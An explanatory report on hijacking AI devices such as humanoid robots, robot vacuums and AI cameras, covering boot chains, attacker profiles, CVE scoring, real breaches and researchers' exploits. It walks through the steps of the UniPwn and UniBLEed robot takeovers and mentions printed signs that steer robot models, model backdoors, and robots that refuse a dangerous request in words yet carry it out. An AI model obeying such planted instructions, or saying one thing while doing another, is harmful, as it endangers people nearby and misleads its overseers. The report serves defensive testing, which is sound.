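# Security testing of AI devices against hijacking

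## What is an AI device, and what counts as hijacking it?

An AI device is a product that runs a trained model on its own hardware and acts on the result. Robots, drones, cars, security cameras and phones can be AI devices, but a speaker that only sends voice recordings to a data centre is not one. Makers put the model on the device because local processing is faster, works without a connection and sends less personal data over the network. However, the model and the computer running it are then in factories, streets and living rooms instead of a guarded data centre, and strangers can physically reach them, as Sen and Dasgupta point out in *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026).

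Hijacking an AI device means controlling what it does without authorization. There are at least four quite different ways to do this, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of what is inside the device.

### From camera to motor

An AI device could be a humanoid robot whose owner has asked it to fetch a cup. The Unitree G1, made in China, is a convenient example because Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took one apart and mapped its hardware and software in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*.

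The camera sends an image to the main processor. In the G1, this is an eight-core chip that handles high-level control and also runs AI models. Running a neural network consists mostly of multiplication, so many devices use an accelerator, a chip (or part of one) built to do this quickly. The network is stored as a file containing its weights, the numbers produced by training. This file is kept alongside the firmware, the low-level software that starts the device and runs its hardware.

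*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on robot security, describes what happens next as a chain of functions, roughly as follows. Perception turns the state of the world *s* into an observation, *o* = P(*s*). A planner combines the observation with the owner's instruction *u* into a plan, *p* = G(*u*, *o*). A policy picks an action, *a* = Π(*o*, *p*). A controller converts the action into motor commands the body can carry out from its current posture *x*, *c* = K(*a*, *x*). In older robots, engineers wrote these steps by hand. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, serves as both G and Π.

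This chain connects to the outside through the radio, the phone app and the maker's cloud. On the G1, the app communicates with the robot over Bluetooth and the internet, cloud servers relay messages, and the robot downloads over-the-air software updates. Mayoral-Vilches counted 22 software services inside the robot, including motion control, speech and updating. They exchange messages through ROS 2, a common robotics framework, in a version that has been unsupported since May 2023. A command has the same effect on a motor whichever of these parts sent it.

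Unlike a smart lamp, which also has a radio, an app and a cloud account, the G1 robot can exert physical force. It has 43 degrees of freedom, and an attacker may be able to cause harm with such a machine just by breaking its connection. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), a threat model for robots run by language models, includes the case of a jammed link that leaves the robot continuing its last command because it has no fail-safe. The robot also carries cameras and microphones into private places. Mayoral-Vilches found that the G1, as shipped, sent audio, visual and spatial data to outside servers without the user's explicit consent.

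The model is also worth stealing. An attacker with physical access or privileged software access can copy the whole model from storage, as Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues note in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026). The maker loses a trade secret, and other devices are put at risk. Oesch, Weber and colleagues explain in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, that a thief can use the copy to develop deceptive inputs that are likely to work on other devices with the same or a similar model.

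The last difference is the hardest for a tester. A door lock is specified to open for the right key and otherwise stay shut, but nobody can write an equivalent specification for a model that maps any image and any sentence to a movement. Gong and colleagues describe systems that refuse a dangerous request in words and carry it out anyway. A tester who reads the reply instead of watching the arm will miss this failure.

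Each of these properties also exists in other devices (a car can exert force, and a baby monitor has a camera), but the combination is unusual.

### What runs first, and what it protects

Everything above assumes that the robot is running the software its maker intended. The start-up sequence is meant to ensure this. For NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which are small computers for robots and similar machines, the company's *Secure Boot* describes the sequence as follows.

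1. The chip runs the BootROM, code that is part of the silicon and that nobody can rewrite.
2. The BootROM reads a fingerprint of the maker's public key from fuses, one-way switches on the chip. A fuse bit that has gone from 0 to 1 can never go back.
3. Using that key, it checks the signature on the bootloader, the program that will load everything else, and runs it only if the signature is good.
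4. The bootloader checks the next stage, this time against a separate set of keys that the maker has to enable separately.
5. The operating system starts and launches the robot's services.

The BootROM and the fuses are the root of trust here, meaning the hardware and fixed code that all later checks rely on. *Roots of Trust*, from the US standards agency NIST, explains that a security mechanism in software is only as trustworthy as every component beneath it, so the checks have to rest on something small and highly reliable. A root of trust supports the later checks but doesn't stop an attack by itself.

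Secure boot is the sequence of checks. It keeps altered software from running after a restart, provided that somebody switched it on, and NVIDIA's *Understanding Security* puts that step in the factory. A chip that supports secure boot may therefore sit in a robot that doesn't use it. Even a complete chain covers only what the maker signed, which may or may not include the model file, and it offers no protection against a bug in genuine software. (Attackers with the device in hand can also defeat weak versions of the chain itself.)

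A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of the processor that protects code and data while the device is running. In *RFC 9397*, Pei, Tschofenig and colleagues define it as an environment in which code from outside, including the main operating system, can neither tamper with the code inside nor read the data that code uses. A maker can keep cryptographic keys there, or allow only the code inside to control an actuator such as a door lock, so that malware with full control of the operating system still cannot unlock the door. Pei and colleagues warn that the level of security varies with the technology. The isolated region usually has little memory, so most designs run only part of an AI model inside it, as Oesch and colleagues report, and the layers left outside are exposed.

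### Four kinds of hijacking

Root access is full control of the device's operating system, which lets an attacker interfere at any point in the chain from camera to motor. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, an exploit that gives this access. It affected four Unitree models, including the G1, through the Bluetooth interface that owners use to give a new robot its Wi-Fi details. According to BeyondMachines, a security news site, the software had built-in keys, its authentication was trivial to bypass, and the robot passed outside text to its operating system without cleaning it first. An attacker needed only to be within Bluetooth range. According to IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, an infected robot could then infect others nearby. The well-known remedies for such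 mistakes are separate credentials for each device and strict handling of received text as data.

An attacker may not need control of the operating system if a legitimate channel accepts their commands. In early 2026 the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his own DJI robot vacuum with a game controller, so he extracted the token that proved to DJI's servers that he owned the vacuum. Fortune (2026) reported that the servers accepted him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries and gave him access to their live camera feeds and floor plans. According to TechRadar, he could also drive them. In the terms used above, he could supply the instruction *u* to other people's machines, and their software carried it out as programmed. The fix for this kind of error has to be made on the server, which must check that each request is authorized for the particular device it concerns.

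Replacing or altering the model changes the functions G and Π but not the channels or the operating system. The attacker may swap the model file on the device, or plant a backdoor during training so that the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. Tsiatsikas and colleagues also count tampering with the preprocessing code, which prepares an image before the model receives it. This tampering makes the results wrong without changing the model's weights.

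To steer an intact model, an attacker needs access only to the scene in front of the camera, the *s* at the start. A printed sign can be enough if the model treats its words as an instruction. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, lists tests on real robots of this method, using a piece of paper, and of a backdoor that survives later retraining of the model. Talking a robot out of its safety rules also belongs in this category because, although the attacker uses the ordinary voice interface, the failure is in the model's judgement rather than in a permission check.

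These need to be kept apart because a defence against one may do nothing against another. Flawless secure boot on every DJI vacuum would not have stopped Azdoufal from gaining access to 7,000 of them, since all of them were running DJI's own software. Securing the server does not protect a robot with the UniPwn flaw from a passer-by with a laptop. A signature on the model file prevents someone from swapping the model, but a sign held up to the camera still works on the genuine model, and a model with a backdoor introduced in the maker's own training run will carry a valid signature. Training the model to ignore such signs does not stop someone with root access, who can send commands to the motors directly. Oesch and colleagues list separate goals, including keeping the model secret, keeping it unaltered, computing its output correctly and making it robust to hostile inputs, and they insist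 that these goals are independent. Calling a device "secure" does not specify which of them it meets.

### What the attacker has to work with

A claim of security also depends on who is attacking. Oesch and colleagues propose four profiles. The right-hand column applies them to the robot.

| Profile | What the attacker can do | With the example robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1, input and query access | Choose inputs and observe the outputs that the device exposes by design | Hold objects up to the camera and watch |
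| A2, software control | Control an application, the operating system or a driver outside the trusted boundary | Run a program on the robot after a break-in |
| A3, device capture | Read storage, use debug interfaces, measure power use or electromagnetic emissions, try limited fault injection | Buy or steal a robot and open its chest |
| A4, laboratory access | Also remove a chip's packaging and probe its circuits | Take the processor to a chip laboratory |

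Fault injection means disturbing a chip's voltage, clock or electromagnetic surroundings so that it skips or corrupts an operation. CLKSCREW, an attack from 2017, caused such faults from software alone by misusing the processor's own power management, and it broke TrustZone, Arm's trusted execution environment. An A2 attacker could therefore do something that the ordering suggests would take the physical access of A3. Conversely, a thief who holds the robot doesn't automatically control the code in its isolated region. This is why Oesch and colleagues say the profiles are not a strict hierarchy, and why a maker who has tested against A3 can't assume that A2 is covered.

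The profiles also cover only attackers of the device itself, so a camera that could resist all four might still be compromised through another network. Oesch and colleagues treat theft of signing keys and compromise of the supply chain as separate scenarios, and they observe that a device that exchanges data with another network relies on that network's security. Their example is the camera company Verkada, where poor passwords and network controls let hackers into 150,000 live customer cameras in 2021.

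Even with the right profile, a claim means little unless it states what Oesch and colleagues call the attacker's budget: the number of queries or side-channel traces, the time and equipment, and the number of captured devices. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite an attack, GenDroid, that fools models without knowing their internal workings and was 99.12% effective with 77 queries. A test that stopped at 50 queries might therefore have passed a model that an attacker would break with slightly more. A trace is one recording of a side channel, the information that leaks through a computation's timing, power use or emissions. Attackers typically average many traces to remove noise, so a defence that withstands a thousand traces may fail against a million.

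The number of captured devices matters for a fleet, meaning all of one maker's devices that share software, credentials or a cloud service. One proposed defence gives each device a slightly different model, so that an attack developed on one works poorly on the rest. Oesch and colleagues expect this benefit to shrink with each device the attacker captures, and want results reported as a function of that number. Evaluators of secure chips already combine the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment an attack requires into a single score, called the attack potential.

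### How flaws get names and scores

Security flaws in products usually enter the public record as CVEs, which are entries in a catalogue of known flaws. A typical entry, *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the product (Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid robot, with firmware up to version 1.5.2), the type of weakness (a critical function without authentication), the publication date (27 August 2026) and two severity scores (7.7 and 7.5). The scores follow different versions of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An entry doesn't imply that a fix exists. In *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), The Hacker News could not verify from any Unitree guidance that fixed firmware had been released.

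CVSS scores run from 0 to 10. In the current versions, a score is medium from 4.0, high from 7.0 and critical from 9.0. The score rates how severe a flaw is, and NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* says it is "not a measure of risk". It doesn't account for how many robots are in use or whether anyone is attacking them. It does account for the conditions an attack requires, which is presumably why a second G1 flaw from the same disclosure, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), has a different score, 8.7, even though both flaws give an attacker root access. One requires the attacker to be on a neighbouring network, and the other requires them to be within Bluetooth range.

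The system is a poor guide to hijacking in particular, partly because it scores flaws one at a time, whereas attackers combine them. BeyondMachines lists four entries for UniPwn, with scores of 4.7, 5.0, 7.3 and 8.2. None is critical, so a reader who repaired only critical flaws would have left the robots open to a complete takeover that spreads from one to another.

The other habit is filling in only part of the score. Version 4.0 of CVSS added metrics for physical safety and a flag for flaws that an attacker can exploit automatically, as a worm does, SecurityWeek reported. This is the information one would most want about a robot. But it is not part of the Base metrics, which are all that the US vulnerability database assesses, according to NIST's account, last updated in June 2024, so robot operators have to work out the rest themselves.

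## Which attacks turn up in practice?

A flaw can have a CVSS score of 9 even if nobody has ever used it. Finding out which attacks matter means comparing three kinds of evidence, which give different answers. Criminals and spies have mostly used weak passwords, missing permission checks and old software flaws. Researchers who examine products on sale report similar mistakes, often in newer and more alarming machines. Laboratory papers on AI security mostly study how to fool or steal the model, which nobody did in any of the malicious cases below.

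Real attacks deserve the most weight because they prove that somebody had both the means and a reason to attack. The record is incomplete, though, because victims miss some attacks and don't report all the ones they notice. A researcher's demonstration proves that an attack works on an actual product, but not that anyone else wants to carry it out. A laboratory paper may prove less if the test gave the attacker knowledge or access that would be hard to get outside the lab.

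### Attacks by criminals and spies

The hacker who breached Verkada in March 2021 got into 150,000 of the company's cameras, which ran AI on board. According to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, the hacker could see patients in psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics, and could get at audio recordings and customers' Wi-Fi credentials. In its complaint, the government blamed weak passwords and inadequate encryption of customer data, neither of which had anything to do with the AI.

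The figure of 150,000 is the number of cameras the hacker could have opened. Verkada found no evidence of access beyond some of the cameras belonging to 97 customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verkada Facing Penalty After Hackers Viewed Sensitive Video Footage*. Both numbers may be right. The proposed settlement obliged the company to run a security programme with outside audits. (It also included a $2.95 million penalty, but that was for unlawful marketing emails.)

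The takeover of Ecovacs robot vacuums in May 2024 was much smaller, but the attackers did move the machines. ABC News' *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024) describes three cases in the United States. In Minnesota, a stranger watched through a family's vacuum and shouted racist abuse through its speaker. On the same day, a hijacked vacuum in Los Angeles was used to chase its owner's dog around the home, and five days later slurs were shouted through one in El Paso at night. Nobody has established how many vacuums the attackers controlled.

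Ecovacs told the Minnesota owner that the cause was probably credential stuffing, in which attackers try usernames and passwords stolen from other websites. This would explain how they got into the account, but not how they got past the four-digit PIN that was supposed to protect the camera and the remote control. Two researchers, Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke, had shown in December 2023 that only the phone app checked the PIN, not the server or the robot, so an attacker who bypassed the app's check didn't need it. The proper fix is to check the PIN somewhere the attacker doesn't control. Ecovacs said it had fixed the flaw, but Giese told ABC News that the fix was insufficient.

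Researchers had also warned Ecovacs of a worse flaw, which gave complete access to the same model over Bluetooth from more than 100 metres away. ABC News considers it an unlikely explanation for the attacks, because the victims lived in cities far apart. A tester who ranked the flaws by severity would have put the Bluetooth flaw first, but the attackers seem to have got in through the owners' accounts.

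Botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices that one operator controls, are the biggest cases by number of devices. In March 2026 the authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Together they had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. Most were connected devices such as video recorders, web cameras and Wi-Fi routers. The operators sold access to other criminals, who used the devices to flood victims' servers with traffic and sometimes demanded money to stop. Some of the floods reached about 30 terabits per second, a record.

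Kimwolf is the most instructive of the four for anyone testing a household robot. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about cybercrime, reports that it could infect devices behind a home router, which normally blocks connections from outside. Many cheap TV boxes contain software that rents out the owner's internet connection to strangers. Kimwolf's operators exploited a flaw in the rental services to get from the TV box to other devices on the same home network. The security firm Synthient disclosed the flaw in January 2026 and many of the services then patched it, but other botnets have copied the method. A tester should therefore assume that an attacker may already be on the home network, and should not treat a service without a password as safe because the robot is behind a router.

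In November 2026 Google and its partners dismantled another botnet, XCPE. Google concluded that Videostrong, a Chinese manufacturer, had itself put the malware on more than 1.3 million TV boxes and sold access to them. The owners' behaviour therefore hardly mattered, and secure boot is little help against a malicious manufacturer. According to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026), investigators found the same malware in telehealth devices and digital signs. Google requires makers of Android devices to pass security tests, but Videostrong found a way to load the malware just after the customer first switched the box on. Google says it has closed that gap.

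None of these botnet counts separates AI devices from other devices, and most routers don't run a trained model. The operators had little use for AI because they were selling internet connections. The counts are best read as evidence of how easily criminals can take over cheap connected devices, which include many AI cameras.

Spies attack cameras to get the pictures. The Record's *Israeli officials say Iran exploiting security cameras to guide missile strikes* reported that during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a former Israeli cybersecurity official warned that Iranians were trying to connect to private cameras to see where their missiles had landed. Check Point Research, part of an Israeli security company, judges that compromised cameras probably helped to assess damage or correct aim in that conflict. It saw another surge in attempts from 28 February 2026, targeting Hikvision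 and Dahua cameras in Israel, Cyprus and four Gulf states, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Surge in Attacks on Surveillance Cameras Linked to Iranian Hackers*. The number of attempts doesn't show how many cameras the attackers took over.

These attacks require little originality. Check Point (2026) lists the seven flaws that attackers exploit most in cameras and related equipment, and three of them date from 2017. Four of the seven are failures to check who is connecting. Working demonstrations are publicly available, and Check Point calls the flaws straightforward to exploit.

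None of these malicious cases involves a humanoid robot. UniPwn and the later Bluetooth attack on the Unitree G1 were both demonstrations by researchers. The discoverer of the Bluetooth attack tested its spread between robots on only two machines in one room. Humanoids are still rare compared with cameras, and it isn't obvious how a criminal would make money from one, but either could change quickly.

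### Flaws on the public record

Researchers' findings far outnumber confirmed attacks. On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of known security flaws in robots, drones and the AI software they depend on. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November.

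Of 1,134 assessed records, 897 (79.1%) describe weaknesses that an attacker could exploit over a network or from nearby, for example by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Only 8 require touching the hardware. The other 229 presumably require the attacker to be running a program on the device already, or to trick a user into opening a file, since CVSS has a separate category for such attacks.

Only 255 records are specific to robots, so the 79.1% figure depends heavily on records for other software. The robot records look worse in some ways. An attacker could exploit the flaws in 167 of them (65.5%) over a network without logging in or needing the user to do anything. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software. Some of the other robot flaws may also have been fixed. For instance, the discoverer of the later G1 flaws says that Unitree released firmware in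 September 2026 that reportedly blocks his attack, but he hasn't checked it himself.

Physical attacks account for 8 of the 1,134 records, less than 1%, but that figure doesn't measure their share of the danger. A weakness gets into the database only if somebody looked for it, found it and published it, and some weaknesses are much cheaper to look for than others. The person who found that one Shark vacuum could command another had bought two vacuums. The maker of the G1 paid $6,700 in rewards for the research on it. Testing whether a robot's secure boot survives fault injection requires special equipment and may ruin several circuit boards. If the attack works, the flaw may be in the chip, and the public catalogue may then list it under the chip's maker instead of the robot's. A model that misreads a doctored sign will often get no entry, because there is no faulty line of code to describe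 and no patched version to recommend.

Remote attacks would probably still lead without this bias, but by less. Apart from the TV boxes that the maker infected, all the malicious cases above also came in over a network, and the attackers weren't choosing targets in order to publish.

The security company VicOne, whose business is protecting cars and robots, helped build the database, according to the Taiwanese outlet iThome's *當Physical AI走進現實* (2026). VicOne therefore has a commercial interest in robot flaws looking numerous and frightening. The researchers behind its Lab R7 also organize the Robotic Hacking Village, the community's event for people who want to break into robots. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the company handles CVE entries for robots and other AI systems that control physical behaviour. Its commercial interest matters little for the counts of remote flaws,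 which outsiders can compare with the original disclosures, but it matters more for the group's estimate that 81 of the robot records (31.8%) could have serious effects on physical safety. The group stresses that this estimate is its own analysis and that these are not proven attacks.

Flaws in software from Open Robotics, the organization behind the ROS framework that the G1 uses, give a rough indication of how often published robot flaws lead to attacks. Radical Notion's *openrobotics Vulnerabilities*, a page from an independent tracking service, lists 34 CVEs for this software since 2020, with an average score of 8.2. Public exploits exist for 22 of them, but none is in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The catalogue can't include attacks that nobody detected, but high scores and public exploits have evidently not led to a known wave of attacks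 on robots.

### What laboratories study

The academic literature gives a very different impression. In their May 2026 review of attacks on AI models that run on devices, Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that about a third of the attack papers were about adversarial inputs (images or other data made to fool a model) and about a quarter were about stealing the model. Two papers covered side channels and other physical attacks, two covered tampering with the model, two covered extracting private data, and one covered draining the battery.

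These shares come from only 17 papers, so reclassifying one paper changes a category's share by about six percentage points. The classification also depends partly on convention. For example, if a paper describes extracting a model and then using the copy to fool the original, the reviewers classify it as theft.

For anyone hoping to learn which attacks are common, the more serious limitation is how Tsiatsikas and colleagues selected papers for their review. They searched for papers about machine learning on devices, kept only those about the stage at which the model processes its input, and excluded work exclusively about servers. Those rules are sensible for a review of AI models, but they would have excluded a paper about the Verkada breach or the Ecovacs PIN. The review therefore can't show whether attackers prefer adversarial inputs to stolen passwords, because it doesn't compare them.

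Evidence about attacks on robots is also often indirect. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, collected about 130 sources on the security of four-legged robots and graded them by how directly they applied. Only 15 offered direct evidence from such robots. Another 74 came from neighbouring fields such as drones and self-driving cars, and the rest were mostly manufacturers' documents and CVE notices. Claims about attacks on four-legged robots may therefore rest on experiments with other machines, such as cars.

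Researchers concentrate on attacks that criminals don't seem to use, probably largely because research rewards novelty. An academic can publish a new way to extract a model, but finding another device with a built-in password is hardly a discovery. Criminals, by contrast, will keep using a flaw from 2017 for as long as it works.

A less reassuring explanation is that attacks on models may be going unrecognized. A botnet that sends 30 terabits per second is hard to overlook, but a camera fooled by a printed pattern logs just one wrong label, and cameras produce wrong labels every day. The lack of known cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety for adversarial inputs than it would be for botnets.

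Some of the laboratory work also uses real products. One paper in the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that 54 of 116 phone apps were vulnerable to tampering with their models. VicOne's researchers showed an audience in Taiwan that a printed flyer was enough to make a robot dog throw a punch instead of making a heart sign. The researchers had trained the dog's model themselves, so the demonstration is weak evidence that any particular product on sale is vulnerable.

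Defences are least mature against the attacks with the least evidence of use in practice. Sabouri rates protections for a robot's communications as already in use, and most defences against misleading sensor input as experimental. In the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, half of the defence papers address model theft and none addresses adversarial inputs. Makers therefore already know how to prevent most of the attacks that criminals have carried out, but they will have far fewer proven defences if criminals start to target sensors.

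### A ranking of the routes

The table below ranks attack routes by the evidence of malicious use, and then roughly by the number of devices reached. It includes one route not discussed so far, the driver software for phone chips, which attackers have exploited in targeted attacks. The costs are rough judgements. The device numbers are not strictly comparable, because some are counts of infected devices and others are counts of devices that an attacker could have broken into.

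| Rank | Route of attack | Field evidence | Cost to the attacker | Devices reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exposed or outdated software on cameras and similar devices | Strong: criminal botnets, and attempts by state-linked spies | Low; exploits are public and criminals rent out access | More than 3 million in four botnets, many of them not AI devices |
| 2 | Malware installed by the maker | Strong: XCPE, 2026 | Low per device, but requires control of the supply chain | More than 1.3 million, mostly TV boxes |
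| 3 | The maker's cloud service or an owner's account | Strong: Verkada, 2021; Ecovacs, 2024 | Low; a weak or stolen password may be enough | From single homes to 150,000 cameras |
| 4 | Driver software for phone chips | Confirmed, in targeted attacks | High; requires rare skills | Selected phones |
| 5 | Bluetooth or Wi-Fi from nearby | Researchers' demonstrations on products | Low; a laptop within range | One at a time, or more if the attack spreads between devices |
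| 6 | Misleading signs or sounds | Demonstrations and laboratory papers | Very low for a printed sign, higher for a pattern tuned to one model | Any vulnerable device that meets the sign or sound |
| 7 | Copying or replacing the model | Laboratory papers, some using real phone apps | Moderate; requires a captured device or control of its software | One at first, then possibly others with the same model |
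| 8 | Physical attack on the chip or boot process | Mainly laboratory work | High; requires equipment, time and devices to damage | One at a time, unless it reveals a key that the fleet shares |

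## How are devices taken over without being touched?

A remote attacker has to use a connection that the maker built, and most AI devices have three. A new device receives its Wi-Fi details over short-range radio, usually Bluetooth. It then exchanges messages with phones and computers on the local network, and it stays connected to the maker's cloud so that the owner can reach it from elsewhere. All three connections exist so that someone can send the device commands, and most of the flaws below are failures to check who sent them.

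### Set-up over Bluetooth

Provisioning, the first set-up of a device, is hard to secure because a new robot has no owner yet and must accept its first instructions from an unknown phone. A good design requires evidence that the person is standing next to the robot, such as a code printed on its body or the press of a button. It also gives each robot its own secret and treats the network name and password only as text to store.

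UniPwn, an exploit that Makris and Finisterre disclosed on 20 September 2025, used three weaknesses in Unitree's robots. The robots encrypted their Bluetooth traffic, but every unit used the same keys, which Makris had posted on the social network X in July. To pass the robot's authorization check, a sender only had to encrypt one fixed word with those keys, the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society reports. The robot then passed the network name and password to a script that ran with root access. If this text had the right form, the script executed part of it as a command, a flaw known as command injection.

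Unitree's robot dogs and humanoids had the same vulnerability because the company derives the firmware of all its models from one codebase, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025). The researchers' published demonstration only restarted a robot. Makris said a real attacker could install a program that runs whenever the robot starts, sends out data and blocks new firmware, so the owner couldn't repair the robot by updating it. He was also worried about the police in Nottinghamshire, in the United Kingdom, who were testing a Unitree Go2 robot dog and had not answered his warnings.

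The researchers called the flaw wormable, meaning that an infected robot could find other robots and infect them without human help. Every affected robot has a Bluetooth radio and the shared keys, which are all the attack needs. An infection spreads widely only if each infected robot infects more than one other, on average, before somebody cleans it. A G1 that is the only robot in a school has no others to infect, but in a warehouse with dozens of G1s, one infected robot might reach most of the others.

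The second Bluetooth attack, UniBLEed, took more work. Security researcher Olivier Laflamme spent about three months on the G1 and published his results on 27 August 2026. By then an attacker needed the particular robot's key, and Laflamme found a way to get it. His attack, publicly listed as CVE-2026-76640, worked roughly as follows.

1. The robot answered Bluetooth messages from a device that had not paired with it. On request, it sent a package containing its key, which only Unitree's cloud could decrypt.
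2. The attacker forwarded the package to Unitree's cloud. The service checked that the request came from a valid Unitree account, which anyone can open for free, but not that the account owned this robot. It sent back the key.
3. With the key, the attacker could log in to the robot's Bluetooth interface and use the Wi-Fi set-up commands that it otherwise refuses.
4. The set-up software copied incoming text into memory without checking that it would fit. The excess overwrote neighbouring data, a mistake called a buffer overflow, and the attacker could use this to run a command with root access.

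The robot places its programs at random positions in memory to hinder this kind of attack, so Laflamme used a second flaw to find them. The attack gave Laflamme control of the computer that moves the robot. Paganini (2026) explains in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that the same key also unlocked the robot's channel for live video and remote control, and that another bug let the attacker force the robot onto a Wi-Fi network of their choosing.

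The error in step 2 was in Unitree's server, not in the robot. Sending out an encrypted package that only the maker can open is a reasonable design, and Laflamme wrote that it was safe in theory. But this design made the security of every G1 EDU depend on a check that Unitree had left out of the server.

Laflamme also described UniBLEed as wormable, though his test with two robots in one room does not show how far an infection would travel. A robot infected through UniPwn already had the keys it needed to infect the next one, whereas UniBLEed needed Unitree's cloud to decrypt a new key for each robot. Unitree could therefore stop the spread across the whole fleet by changing one server.

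Unitree fixed the cloud flaw between 1 July and 6 August 2026, before the publication. According to The Hacker News, the attack now requires an account linked to the target robot or a key that the attacker already has. A key recovered before the fix may still be useful. The memory error is in the robot's own firmware, which takes longer to repair. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that firmware version 1.5.5.0 blocks the attack, but Laflamme hasn't checked this. Installing it is still worthwhile for G1 EDU owners, since the cloud fix leaves the faulty code in place. Nobody has confirmed whether other Unitree models have the same two flaws.

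Unitree handled the two reports quite differently. Makris and Finisterre first wrote to Unitree about UniPwn in May 2025, and the company stopped replying in July. It announced only on 29 September, after the disclosure, that it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute them soon. Laflamme, by contrast, described his work with Unitree's security team as close to ideal.

In a study of the G1 dated 19 September 2025, one day before UniPwn was disclosed, Mayoral-Vilches gave the robot a security rating of B+ and described its security architecture as probably the most elaborate yet seen in a commercial robot. His comparison table lists the G1 as having no hardcoded secrets, but the same study reports that all G1 robots share a fixed encryption key, which he recovered in less than 0.02 seconds.

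The praise was mostly for the way the G1 encrypts its configuration files. The shared key opens only the outer of two layers. The inner layer depends on details of the individual robot, and more than 500 attempts to work out the transformation failed. This protects Unitree's trade secrets quite well, but it doesn't control who can give the robot orders over Bluetooth, and an attacker using UniPwn never had to read those files. The grade was also relative to an industry average that fails four of the table's five criteria.

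In *Cybersecurity AI*, a short companion paper, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) call the Bluetooth takeover trivial, but they also call the robot's architecture the most mature they have observed in commercial robotics. Both judgements can be true, but only the first would help someone decide whether to let the robot into a building.

### The local network

Many devices trust anything on the same network. This might have been defensible when a home network contained two computers and a printer, but botnets like Kimwolf have since reached devices behind home routers, and a university network has thousands of users. A robot should require proof of the sender's identity for every message that can move it or change its software, and it should check that the message wasn't altered on the way.

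This is a particular problem for robots. Dozens of programs inside a robot exchange messages through a system such as DDS, which ROS 2 normally runs on. A program publishes a message on a named channel, and every program that subscribes to the channel receives it. DDS has optional security features, but without them it treats all participants as parts of the same machine. If the robot also exposes these channels to the Wi-Fi network, a stranger's laptop can send and receive messages too. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the G1 sends its microphone, camera and laser-scanner data over such channels unencrypted, so anyone on the same part of the network can receive it.

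On the Unitree Go2 robot dog, an attacker could not only listen but also run programs. Owners can write small programs for the robot by assembling blocks in a phone app. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) reports that the channel for these programs accepted them from any device on the network, with no login, and that the robot ran them with root access. Laflamme and a colleague, Ruikai, found this flaw, CVE-2026-27509, two days after the robot arrived. They could also tie the planted program to a button combination on the owner's controller, so that it remained available for later use.

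The attack failed on a newer version of the firmware because Unitree had hidden the channels. On the same day, Laflamme found another way to reach the same vulnerable code. The phone app stores ready-made programs in a database on the phone, and when he altered one, the app sent it to the robot, which ran it. This second flaw (CVE-2026-27510) is harder to exploit because an attacker would need control of the owner's phone or a way to get an altered program into the app. Unitree had blocked one route to the dangerous function without changing the function itself. A more robust fix is to run users' programs in a restricted environment where they can control the robot's movements but can't access the operating system.

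Unitree released patches in version 1.1.13 on 24 February 2026 and began to vet the programs that users upload to its marketplace. Laflamme expects the first flaw to remain in the EDU version, which universities buy precisely because they can program it freely. That is a real trade-off and not just negligence, but it leaves the customer responsible for keeping strangers off the robot's network. (The disclosure itself was also leaky. In November 2025 the technical report, which the pair had sent only to Unitree, turned up on X.)

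The G1 EDU has a local-network flaw, CVE-2026-76639, which Laflamme used in his Bluetooth attack. INCIBE lists three weaknesses that an attacker could combine. A service passed messages from the network to the robot's internal channels without checking who sent them. An encryption key was readable by every program on the robot. The chatbot, which accepts files as background knowledge, let the sender choose where on the robot to store them. An attacker could put a file in a folder whose contents another service would run with root access. The chatbot should have kept all uploads in one folder from which nothing can run.

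Similar mistakes occur in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics that armed forces and security teams use. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) describes three flaws connected with version 5.5.0 of the robot's controller app.

| Flaw | Missing check | What the attacker gains | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-12989 | No login for the administration page and control interface | Live video, steering, sensor settings, and commands including the emergency stop | 8.7 |
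| CVE-2026-12990 | No proper check of the app or of who is already in control | A hidden second session beside the real operator's, with video and partial control | 7.7 |
| CVE-2026-12991 | No cryptographic proof that messages are genuine and unaltered | The ability to cut off the operator and keep them from regaining control | 8.7 |

The attacker must already be on the robot's network, so the Wi-Fi password may be its only protection. INCIBE lists no known exploitation, but its advisory listed no solution when published on 27 July 2026, and Modern Robotics & A.I. found no change on 4 December.

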